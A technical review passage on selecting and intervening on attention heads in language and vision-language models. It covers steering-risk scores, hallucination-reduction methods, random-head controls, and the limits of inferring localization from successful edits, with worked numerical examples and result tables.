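To find the tokens that matter for ordinary tasks, the researchers ran the model without steering on 4,000 examples of mathematics, reading and other tasks. For each head, they called the smallest set of tokens that received 80 percent of its attention the focus tokens, and the remaining tokens the tail. A head's risk score measures how much the steering vector changes the gap between the two:

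$$R_h = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(r \cdot (k_a - k_b))^2\right]}{\|r\|^2}$$

Suppose the focus token $a$ is a price in a mathematics problem, with key (1, 0), and the tail token $b$ is an unimportant word, with key (0, 1). The steering vector is (−1, 3). The keys differ by (1, −1), so steering changes the gap between the tokens' attention scores in proportion to −4, which moves attention from the price to the unimportant word. The risk score is 16/10, or 1.6.

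The paper's correction, SKOP, removes the part of the vector that lies along the differences between focus and tail keys. In the example, this leaves (1, 1), which raises both scores equally and has a risk of zero. With real heads, SKOP removes several directions, enough to account for 90 percent of the variation in these differences.

Because the formula squares the change, a vector that increased attention to the price would get the same risk score as one that reduced it by the same amount. The score measures how strongly steering shifts attention between important and unimportant tokens, not whether the shift is harmful, so the researchers also had to measure how steering affected the model's abilities.

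In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was steered toward power-seeking while it solved 100 mathematics problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery cost \$15, but the steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. It made false claims of this kind on 11 problems, compared with one when SKOP corrected the steering vector and none without steering. With SKOP, its answers expressed power-seeking almost as strongly as with ordinary steering.

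Steering the high-risk heads was more effective than steering the heads that best separated the concept, but it also did more damage. A further experiment on TruthfulQA measured this trade-off by steering different sets of heads at the same strength. Truthfulness is the score for answers that are both true and informative, and utility is average accuracy on common-sense and mathematics questions.

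| Heads steered | Truthfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Only the 20% with the highest risk | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Only the other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All, with weaker vectors in high-risk heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| All, with SKOP in high-risk heads | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Steering only the high-risk heads gained 8.4 points of truthfulness and lost 29.1 points of utility, or about 3.5 points lost for each one gained. For the other heads, the loss was about 1.3 points for each one gained. If steering can only be switched on or off in each head, it is therefore better to leave the high-risk heads unsteered. SKOP is a better option because it keeps most of the truthfulness gained by steering every head while losing much less utility.

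In the row with weaker vectors, the researchers shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after SKOP, but kept their direction. Truthfulness was almost the same as with SKOP, but utility was 26 points lower. SKOP's advantage therefore comes from removing particular directions rather than from steering more weakly.

Risk scores can also help decide how many heads to correct. Applying SKOP to the riskiest 10 percent of heads recovered most of the lost utility, and going beyond 20 percent recovered no more. The 20 percent cut-off suits corrections to heads that the method is already steering, but it may not suit ablation or attention reweighting.

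Attention patterns can also be a poor criterion for choosing heads. Jiang and colleagues compared MACI with ASCD, a method that selects heads using attention statistics. ASCD increased hallucinations in four of the five models and lowered accuracy on neutral questions in all five, by more than 12 points in three of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ASCD's criterion fails to separate heads specific to hallucination from heads with general functions. However, ASCD also changes how the model selects its output tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of heads.

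### Graded and two-sided changes

A selected head can be weakened instead of removed. SPIN, a 2025 method for vision-language models, multiplies the outputs of heads that attend little to the image by a small factor. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a factor of 0.1 for 20 percent of the heads. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.8 to 43.2 percent, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78.9 to 73.7 percent. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from mentioning fewer objects.

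Attention reweighting can be graded token by token. CodeSteer gives every token a relevance $p_t$, based on an analysis of which statements affect the program's output, and changes the attention weights in the selected heads to

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t = \frac{\alpha_t \,(p_t + \varepsilon)^\beta}{\sum_u \alpha_u \,(p_u + \varepsilon)^\beta}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps tokens with zero relevance from losing all their weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change, with $\beta = 0$ leaving the weights as they were. Suppose a head puts 0.4 of its attention on a token with a relevance of 0.4, and 0.6 on one with a relevance of 0.1. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the first token's weight rises to 0.57 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to 0.73 with $\beta = 1$.

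The region-based recalibration of Xu and colleagues also adjusts heads by different amounts, hardly changing those close to their layer's consensus. Masking a selected head would remove everything it contributes, including information about objects it had located correctly. Recalibration is safer in this respect, as long as the consensus points to the right region.

Interventions can also strengthen some heads while weakening others, as in Intervene-All-Paths, a 2025 method for vision-language models. According to Jiang and colleagues, the method groups heads by whether they carry information from image to text or from text to text.

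A two-sided change can be smaller than a one-sided one. In the earlier example of a false premise, the driving heads add 1.5 to the false answer's lead and the resisting heads subtract 1.0. Weakening only the driving heads corrects the answer if the cut exceeds a third. If we weaken the driving heads and strengthen the resisting heads by the same share $x$, we need

$$1.5\,(1 - x) < 1.0\,(1 + x)$$

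which holds when $x$ is above 0.2. The drawback is that both labels now have to be right. If a head labelled as resisting actually drives the error on some prompts, strengthening it makes those errors more likely.

CREST's early experiments tested both strengthening and weakening the same heads. On one mathematics problem, the model originally took 17 steps. Suppressing detours reduced this to 12 steps and encouraging them increased it to 45, but all three solutions reached the right answer. The better direction depends on the problem, because detours can waste time on easy problems but may help the model catch mistakes on hard ones.

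### Detecting a conflict first

A harmful head on one prompt may be useful on another, so it can make sense to change it only when needed. MACI does this in four steps:

1. While the model reads the prompt, MACI records the outputs of 40 resisting heads at the last token and averages them.
2. A probe, trained on labelled questions, uses this average to estimate the probability that the question conflicts with the image.
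3. If the probability is below a threshold, the model answers normally.
4. If it is above the threshold, MACI sets the driving heads' outputs to zero while the model writes its answer.

The driving heads would detect conflicts about as well as the resisting heads. Jiang and colleagues use the resisting heads for detection so that the intervention doesn't change the heads the detector relies on.

The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen misleading question above a randomly chosen neutral one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On questions about objects, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.95 across the five models. Without further training, the probe achieved between 0.77 and 0.89 on false premises about attributes such as colour.

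The table below gives hallucination rates on misleading questions about objects and accuracy on neutral versions of the same questions, all as percentages. The last column repeats the accuracy measurement with a different language model as judge.

| Model | Hallucination | Hallucination without detector | Accuracy | Accuracy, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.83 → 24.10 | 22.50 | 78.18 → 77.73 | 75.04 → 75.29 |
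| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.51 → 26.39 | 25.93 | 74.68 → 74.60 | 72.39 → 70.18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.39 → 26.24 | 22.43 | 71.85 → 69.95 | 68.12 → 65.14 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.03 → 46.83 | 42.87 | 73.46 → 68.80 | 71.62 → 68.34 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.35 → 67.58 | 66.13 | 63.39 → 56.90 | 62.09 → 60.64 |

By the main judge's scores, MACI reduced hallucinations in every model. Accuracy fell by less than two points in three models, by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and by 6.5 in LLaVA. The second judge's scores showed a loss of only 1.5 points in LLaVA but larger losses than the main judge's in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, so the exact loss of accuracy is uncertain.

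When the detector doesn't fire, MACI leaves the model unchanged. If the main judge gave identical answers the same score, the detector must therefore have fired on at least 6.5 percent of LLaVA's neutral questions. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the driving heads in InternVL3 and LLaVA may be less specific to conflicts, which would make each false alarm more harmful.

Hallucinations fell by 0.5 to 4.0 points less with the detector than without it. The difference was larger on SCI, the second benchmark of false premises, where the average reduction was 7.9 points with the detector and 12.4 without it, presumably because the detector missed more conflicts in unfamiliar questions. Jiang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for removing the driving heads without the detector, so we cannot tell how much accuracy the detector preserved.

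False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where misleading questions are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of conflicts and fires on 10 percent of neutral questions. If 10 of 1,000 questions contain a conflict, it will fire on 9 of those and on 99 neutral questions. A threshold chosen on a benchmark with many conflicts could therefore be too low for everyday use.

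### Acting when attention to the image falls

An intervention may also be needed for only part of an answer. Jana and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B was more likely to hallucinate an object when it attended weakly to the image. They sorted about 3,000 object mentions into nine groups by average attention score on image tokens. About 28 percent of the mentions in the lowest group were hallucinated, compared with 9 to 12 percent in groups with more attention.

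Their method, BRACS, computes this average, $h$, in each of a chosen set of layers whenever the model produces a token. It acts only if $h$ is below a threshold $\tau$. If $g$ is the direction in which changing the residual stream raises $h$ fastest, the smallest sufficient correction is

$$\theta = \frac{\max(\tau - h,\, 0)}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

Suppose $g$ is (3, 4) and the threshold is −5. When $h$ is −7, BRACS adds (0.24, 0.32) to the residual stream, which raises the score by 2. When $h$ is −5.5, it adds a quarter as much, and when $h$ is −4, it adds nothing.

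BRACS chooses when and in which layers to intervene, but not which heads to change, because $h$ averages over every head in a layer. This is a weakness because heads differ in how their attention to the image relates to hallucination, as *Role-Break in Attention Heads* found in the same LLaVA model.

Jana and colleagues designed the threshold to avoid spoiling captions that were already right. In one of their examples, the unmodified model correctly captioned a photograph of people flying kites, but PAI, a method that strengthens attention to the image throughout, added a giraffe statue and a boat to the caption. Their own correction, when applied at every step, added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light to the caption of a photograph of a yellow bus.

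They also found 28 yes-or-no questions, out of 3,000, where the unmodified model and BRACS correctly answered that an object was present but at least one of four always-on methods answered that it was not. These cases show that constant correction can do harm, but the search covered only examples that favoured BRACS, not questions that BRACS got wrong and another method got right.

BRACS lowered the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object from 47.8 to 40.0 percent, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 78.9 to 77.3 percent. Both results were better than SPIN's. However, LLaVA's score on a set of 60 open-ended questions fell from 58.2 to 54.8, so limiting the correction did not prevent every side effect.

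The threshold rules out few layers. On 500 questions, BRACS acted in an average of 13.5 of its 16 chosen layers. The results also depend on which threshold is used. On the hardest set of yes-or-no questions, LLaVA without steering had an accuracy of 83.57 percent and an F1 of 82.07. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it recognises. The table shows how many points each threshold added to or took from these scores.

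| Threshold | Change in accuracy | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.34 | −0.43 |
| −5 | +0.10 | +0.96 |
| −4 | −2.34 | +0.19 |
| −3 | −3.77 | −0.67 |

Only a threshold of −5 improved both measures. Jana and colleagues chose it using these same questions, so the small gain would probably be even smaller on new ones. Multiplying the strength of the correction by 1.5 lowered F1 to 81.70, slightly worse than no steering.

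### Changes from token to token

Even a correct decision at the start of an answer may not remain correct. CodeSteer allows for this by changing the tokens it favours as the answer grows. It leaves the reading of the prompt unsteered, then combines the relevance of the code, $\bar{p}_t$, with a preference for recent text, $r_t$:

$$p_t = (1 - \rho)\,\bar{p}_t + \rho\, r_t$$

The value of $\rho$ can differ between stages of the answer. A low value early on keeps attention on the program, while a higher one later lets the model draw more on its own reasoning. But CodeSteer steers the same heads throughout, which it chooses using attention at the first generated token.

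A fixed set of heads may become unsuitable because the heads that retrieve information can change from token to token. For example, the weaker retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues identified copied only part of a needle, so a head that finds the first word of an answer may contribute nothing to the next. DySCO, another decoding method, rescales attention at each decoding step, so it can adapt to such changes, unlike a single adjustment made before the answer.

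## Testing whether a selective intervention worked

Suppressing 30 chosen heads might reduce a model's errors because those heads caused them, because disturbing any 30 heads would have the same effect, or because the model now produces so little text that it has fewer chances to make errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to make several comparisons and measure more than the errors themselves.

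### Six conditions to compare

Ideally, researchers run the same test inputs under six conditions.

| Heads changed | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| None | Did anything improve? |
| Selected | How large is the effect of the intervention? |
| All | Does choosing heads have any advantage over changing every head? |
| Random, matched in number and layer | Would an equally large change elsewhere in the same layers have worked? |
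| Complement (all except the selected heads) | Do the heads left out also contribute to the benefit, or mainly to the harm? |
| Heads with the opposite sign | Does the score predict the direction of the effect? |

Suppose the error rate is 30 percent with no change, 20 percent with the selected heads changed and 28 percent with random heads changed. Changing heads at random accounts for 2 points of the 10-point drop, and the choice of heads accounts for the other 8. If changing all heads also gives 20 percent, selection is worthwhile only if it does less damage elsewhere. In Zeng and colleagues' V-Steer comparison, steering only the selected heads produced similar compliance to steering all heads, but less broken text.

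Removing heads that have opposite effects on an error provides a check that removing random heads cannot. General damage would probably push the error rate in the same direction whichever heads one removes. Jiang and colleagues found that hallucinations fell when they removed heads that drive them and rose when they removed heads that resist them, a pattern that damage alone explains poorly.

The conditions should otherwise be alike, including in the kind of replacement value they use, since zeroing and averaging can give different results. But the strength of the intervention should be tuned separately for each, because a strength that suits 30 heads may be far too strong for 1,000.

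### Random heads as a baseline

The random control that Basile and colleagues used for Head Pursuit is a good example to follow. Each random set has as many heads in every layer as the selected set, because the earlier a head is, the more later computation it can affect. The random sets also exclude every selected head, since including one would give a random set some of the selected set's effect. They drew ten random sets and reported the median and the spread, so that one unusual draw could not decide the result.

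In one test, reversing the outputs of the selected heads reduced the median number of toxic replies to 66 percent of the original on one benchmark and 49 percent on the other. Reversing the outputs of 32 random heads left it at 113 and 95 percent.

Ten sets are still too few for a conventional significance test. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the probability of ranking so high by chance is

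$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With ten comparison sets, $p$ cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the selected heads beat all of them. With twenty, it can be as low as 0.048. A researcher who tests 12 selections needs stronger evidence for each, since one could easily do well by luck. With 250 sets, the lowest possible $p$ is 0.004, which is still just below 0.05 when multiplied by 12.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used this test on Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked heads by 12 measures of attention to the relevant part of an image and took the top 100 from each ranking. In the first of two tests, they showed the model four photographs in a grid and forced the selected heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong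 one.

None of the 12 selections steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so the result of a comparison with only one set would have depended heavily on which set was drawn. The steering was extreme. It added 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen region and subtracted 10,000 from those of the rest of the image, and a gentler version might still show a difference between selected and random heads.

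For the other test, they blocked the same heads from attending to the image at all and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. They subtracted the drop for an unrelated image to cancel general effects of the blocking. One selection scored 0.126, while its matched random sets averaged −0.001. Blocking whole layers, or as many as 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025, so general damage cannot account for the difference. The model evidently needed some of the selected heads to answer, even though they were no better than other heads for redirecting the model.

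In language models too, ablating selected heads can have a much larger effect than ablating random ones. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. They chose heads that attended to many records on one set of prompts, then ablated them on new prompts. This changed the answers by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count in Qwen3-8B and 24.7 percent in Gemma-4-E4B. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed them by 4.0 and 6.0 percent. These figures include changes in either direction, so they show that the answers depend on the selected heads, but not that every change made an answer worse.

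### Repairs and breakages

An intervention that corrects some wrong answers usually spoils some right ones. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before the change, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the intervention fixes and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta a = f(1-a) - b\,a$$

Suppose it fixes 20 percent of errors and breaks 5 percent of correct answers. The table shows the result for 100 questions.

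| Accuracy before | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 points |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 points |

The break-even accuracy is $f/(f+b)$, which is 80 percent here. The same intervention can therefore improve a weak model but harm a strong one, or help on a benchmark of hard questions but do harm in everyday use. The formula weights both kinds of error equally, so the break-even point is lower if breaking a right answer is worse than leaving a wrong one alone.

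Katzy, Popescu and colleagues counted both repairs and breakages in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They studied StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on Java tasks such as predicting the end of a line. For each task, they trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's next token would be right. They scored each head by how strongly its pattern pushed the classifier toward "right" or "wrong".

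They then zeroed growing numbers of heads, from 1 up to 800 if the model had that many. They chose the heads most associated with right answers, those most associated with wrong answers, those with scores near zero, or random heads. Each time, they tested the model on 1,000 tokens the unmodified model had predicted correctly and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Removing a few high-scoring heads helped. The best result was on line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, where the removal repaired 271 more answers than it broke. On text strings, one of the harder tasks for the classifier, the largest net gain was 112, in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing more heads eventually made every right answer wrong without repairing any wrong ones. In the smallest model, this took 200 heads associated with right answers, or 100 associated with wrong ones, on text strings, and twice as many of either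 kind on line endings. When random heads or heads with scores near zero were removed, performance declined only gradually.

A net gain of 271 right answers on 2,000 tokens is 13.6 percentage points, but the tokens were chosen so that half were errors before the intervention. If the intervention broke no right answers, it fixed 27.1 percent of errors, and a model with 90 percent accuracy would gain 2.7 points. If it broke 5 percent of right answers, it must have fixed 32.1 percent of errors for the same net gain, and the 90-percent model would lose 1.3 points. Anyone who wants to apply the result needs separate counts of errors fixed and right answers broken.

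Zeroing a few of the heads most associated with right answers could also raise accuracy. The classifier therefore seems to have found influential heads, but the direction of its score didn't show whether they were helpful or harmful. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing some heads ends the competition, but they say this needs more research.

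### Measuring the target and the side effects

Besides causing new errors on the target task, an intervention may reduce a model's general ability or make its writing less fluent. MACI's detector, for example, addressed a loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, which measuring only the hallucination rate would have missed.

When Basile and colleagues suppressed concepts in LLaVA-NeXT's captions, they checked the quality of the text separately. Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words, so that "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a small dachshund wearing a sweater". The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Some of the loss is intended, because people mention colours, but CIDEr doesn't separate intended from unintended loss. For toxic replies, they also counted toxic words that they had deliberately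 left out of the list used to select heads. These words became rarer too, so the effect extended beyond the list.

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) proposes effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality as criteria for an intervention. Its method learns multipliers for the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward blocks at particular token positions, but the criteria apply equally well to heads.

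Take the prompt "Rome is in", with "Italy" as the correct token $c$ and "France" as the wrong token $w$. Let $z^+$ be the logits after the intervention and $z^-$ the logits after the same intervention in reverse. Effectiveness is

$$E = -\,\text{mean}\left[\max(0,\, z^+_w - z^+_c) + \max(0,\, z^-_c - z^-_w)\right]$$

The score is zero if the intervention always puts the correct token level with or ahead of the wrong one, and the reverse intervention always puts the wrong token level with or ahead of the correct one. If "France" stays 0.5 ahead after the intervention, the score for this prompt is −0.5. Including the reverse makes the criterion demanding, because general damage is unlikely to shift the answer in the intended direction both times.

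Faithfulness penalises changes to the model's other predictions. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions after the intervention and its reverse, then

$$F = -\,\text{mean}\left[D_{KL}(p^+ \| p) + D_{KL}(p^- \| p)\right]$$

This sense of faithfulness differs from the one in debates about attention maps. The formula has a drawback, because the distributions include the two answers. Suppose "Italy" has a probability of 0.2 and "France" 0.6, and the intervention swaps these probabilities without affecting any other token. The first KL divergence is then 0.44, although the intervention did what it should. Comparing only the relative probabilities of the other tokens would avoid this problem.

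Minimality, or sparsity, measures how few places the intervention noticeably changes. Stoehr and colleagues count the multipliers that differ from the no-change value by at least 0.01. For an intervention on heads, the equivalent is the number of heads changed. A sparse intervention is easier to interpret, but it can still be drastic.

The three criteria conflict, so one intervention rarely does best on all three. In tests on GPT-2, interventions that were very effective on the training prompts tended to change unrelated predictions more on new prompts. Reporting only effectiveness on the training prompts would have favoured interventions with larger side effects.

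### An intervention on 32 heads in LLaVA

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, August 2026) shows how controls can change how a good result should be interpreted. The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 1,024 heads. The researchers had the model describe 200 photographs and marked every object it mentioned as present or hallucinated. They ranked heads by how much their attention to the image fell around hallucinated words. They then ablated heads one at a time, including some low-ranked ones, measured the change in the log-probability of the hallucinated word, and kept the 32 heads with the largest effects.

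They intervened in two ways. The first was an adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights, which they restricted to the 32 heads. They trained it to prefer human captions to LLaVA's own captions with hallucinations. The second was a penalty that acts while the model writes. If $g$, the average share of attention that the 32 heads give to the image, falls below 0.08, the logit of every object word changes by

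$$10\,(g - 0.08)$$

At $g = 0.05$ this lowers object words by 0.3, and can never lower them by more than 0.8. The table shows the results on 400 photographs set aside for testing.

| Method | Captions with a hallucinated object | Object mentions that were hallucinated | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Penalty | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
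| Both | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

With both interventions, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent, far more than chance would explain. But the captions also became less than half as long, and they mentioned 70 percent of the real objects, down from 78 percent. Human captions are short, so the training taught the model to write shorter captions as well as more accurate ones.

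To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on random heads, with the same number in each layer and none of the selected ones. On a separate set of 200 photographs, 40.0 percent of this adapter's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 10.0 percent for the adapter trained on the selected heads. The random-head adapter did no better than the unmodified model, so extra trainable weights and new training data alone cannot explain the improvement.

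This control leaves several doubts. It uses only one random set, and Kadir and Sonntag's experiments show how much results can vary between such sets, at least for steering. The selected-head adapter's results also differ between 10.0 percent on these photographs and 26.5 percent on the main 400, a gap that sampling error alone would rarely produce and that Sandhu and colleagues do not explain. They also compare the two adapters only on hallucination. If training shortened the captions only when it acted on the selected heads, those heads may have more to do with caption length than with identifying what is in the photographs.

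The other control addressed length by giving every method the same limit on the number of tokens.

| Token limit | Unmodified: hallucination rate | Unmodified: words | Both interventions: hallucination rate | Both interventions: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

The advantage remained at every limit, so cutting captions off early does not fully explain it. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the method reduces hallucination but makes the model more conservative, and they do not claim that the captions are better overall.

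Comparing rows with similar caption lengths suggests that length explains much of the effect. The modified model with a limit of 128 tokens wrote 43.7 words on average, close to the 49.5 of the unmodified model with a limit of 64. Their hallucination rates were 21.5 and 28.0 percent, a difference of 6.5 points compared with the original 14. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated differed even less, at 9.2 and 10.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the 64-token limit often cut captions off mid-description, whereas a model that generates a short but complete caption selects what to include.

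Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a properly length-matched comparison. They also did not train an adapter on all 1,024 heads, so their results cannot show that restricting it to 32 was better. Length limits also affect comparisons with other methods. SPIN, for example, had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the unmodified model at 128 tokens but a slightly higher one at 64.

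### Circular selection and misleading scores

Testing heads on the data used to choose them exaggerates their effect. Suppose none of a model's 1,024 heads influences an error, but random variation gives each head's measured effect a standard deviation of 1 point. The 32 heads with the best measurements will appear to reduce the error by about 2.25 points each on average. On new data, their average effect would be close to zero. Tuning the number of heads on the test data also exaggerates the effect, but less severely.

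In their study of heads that copy a repeated name, Dahiya and Blondin chose candidate heads on one set of prompts, ranked them on a second, and fixed the list before measuring any effect on a third. For the final test, they also computed the heads' replacement outputs from prompts that shared neither names nor sentence templates with the test prompts. A head therefore could not pass the test just because it suited particular names or phrasings.

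They also guarded against a misleading score. The correct name's lead over the repeated name can grow simply because the repeated name loses support, even if the model now prefers some unrelated name. Their stricter measure subtracts the larger of two logits, those of the repeated name and of a name absent from the prompt:

$$\text{margin} = z_{\text{correct}} - \max(z_{\text{repeated}},\, z_{\text{absent}})$$

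Suppose the logits for the correct, repeated and absent names are 4, 5 and 3 before the change and 3, 2 and 3.5 after it. The correct name's lead over the repeated one rises from −1 to +1, but the margin rises only from −1 to −0.5, because the absent name now has the highest logit. In the experiments, the lead over the repeated name improved reliably in all four models tested. The margin also rose in all four, but the improvement was statistically clear in only two.

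A score can also count broken text as success. Kadir and Sonntag describe an earlier study that steered heads toward one panel of a comic strip and reported that answers followed the steering 83.1 percent of the time. They say the released code uses a language model as judge and requires it to pick a panel even when the answer is meaningless. With six panels, a judge that guesses would credit about one in six meaningless answers to the steering. Kadir and Sonntag instead read only the probabilities of four answer letters and rescale them to sum to one. This removes the judge, but it would also hide cases where the model had stopped answering with a letter.

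If a researcher picks heads because they attend to the image, maps showing them attending to the image add no evidence that the choice was right. Dahiya and Blondin found the head that suppresses the repeated name in mature models by its effect on the answer, then observed that it attends to the name's second mention and lowers the name's logit. They are careful to say that such measurements "characterise the selected heads rather than confirming the selection". The measurements would test the selection only if a hypothesis had predicted the results and other heads had not shown them.

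### A successful edit may not locate a behaviour

Even in a well-controlled experiment, an edit can produce a behaviour when the edited location has no special role in that behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes for truthfulness.

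Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and questions from TruthfulQA. With the usual vectors, the 16 heads that the probes selected did much better than 16 random heads. They repeated the random draw 16 times, and the difference was very unlikely to be chance ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). By the standards of most work on head selection, this is strong evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

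However, the vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector, so the random heads may have failed because of bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. If $x$ is the residual stream after the layer's attention block, $o$ the outputs of all the layer's heads and $S$ the chosen heads, the edit is

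$$\tilde{x} = x + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_O^h\, b_h$$

Training sets the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds through each chosen head, and the vector $a$, which determines how strongly the edit acts on the current input.

Applied to the selected heads, these edits made answers about as truthful and informative as training the output matrices of every attention layer did. But the edits often worked equally well on the random heads that had failed before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the fully trained model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample was representative, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, and it would not be useful to say that the behaviour is located in any one of them.

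The edits are less local than they appear, which slightly weakens the single-head result. Only the chosen head writes the change, but the strength of the change depends on $a \cdot o$, which uses the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The experiment also covers only one model and one concept. On multiple-choice questions, though, editing the selected heads improved the model's scores slightly more than editing random heads did. None of this justifies inferring where truthfulness is located from the success of an edit.

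The objection also applies to the random control in the LLaVA study. The random-head adapter failed under the training recipe that worked for the selected heads, but Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads benefited from higher learning rates, so a different recipe might have worked for the random heads. The control supports choosing those 32 heads for that method, but it is much weaker evidence that hallucination originates in them.

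### Useful interventions and correct explanations

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists three questions that a successful edit alone does not answer: whether edits work better where the evidence of localisation is stronger, whether editing the chosen component is necessary for the result, and whether another component would have been a better choice. These questions matter more for some claims about heads than for others.

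| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The intervention is useful | A better outcome on new inputs, with acceptable side effects |
| Choosing these heads helps | A better result than many matched random sets and than all heads |
| The model relies on these heads | Blocking them does specific harm that blocking random heads does not |
| The heads perform a particular function | Changing what they read changes their output as the function predicts |

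A user who wants fewer hallucinations needs only the first claim, which would remain true even if 200 other sets of heads worked equally well. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads needs the third and probably the fourth, because changes in other heads could alter the behaviour unnoticed. Specific harm shows that the model relied on the heads, but a lack of harm doesn't show that it didn't, because backup heads may have taken over.

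Dahiya and Blondin give an example of evidence for a function. They found that their selected heads worsened the preference for the right name, but they called them copying heads only after the heads' output had followed a substituted name.

Repairing a failure from inside the model does not establish what caused it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied models that lose an ability when they have to combine it with another. Inserting a working internal state into the smaller of the paper's base models restored the missing behaviour in 19 of 30 cases. The paper notes that this shows what the inserted state can do, not how the failure normally arises. By the same reasoning, a failed search for a responsible component rules out only the interventions the researchers tried, and does not prove that the cause is spread across the model.

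The reverse inference also fails, because a good explanation need not provide a way to control the model. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) traced errors with minus signs in mathematics to late layers and a single direction in each of five models. The same intervention at these layers succeeded in 4 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. The paper attributes the failures partly to other components that write the same sign and to later layers that restore it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and could predict from its activations whether its answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution. None of the directions they found consistently improved the model's reasoning, even those optimised to do so.

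Testing a weak version of an intervention may predict its effects better than detailed knowledge of where the model represents information. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several ways to forecast the effect of steering a layer. Measures of where the model represents a fact added little to the forecast. The best predictor was the model's response to a weak version of the same intervention. The researchers kept these weak trials separate from the stronger interventions they wanted to predict.
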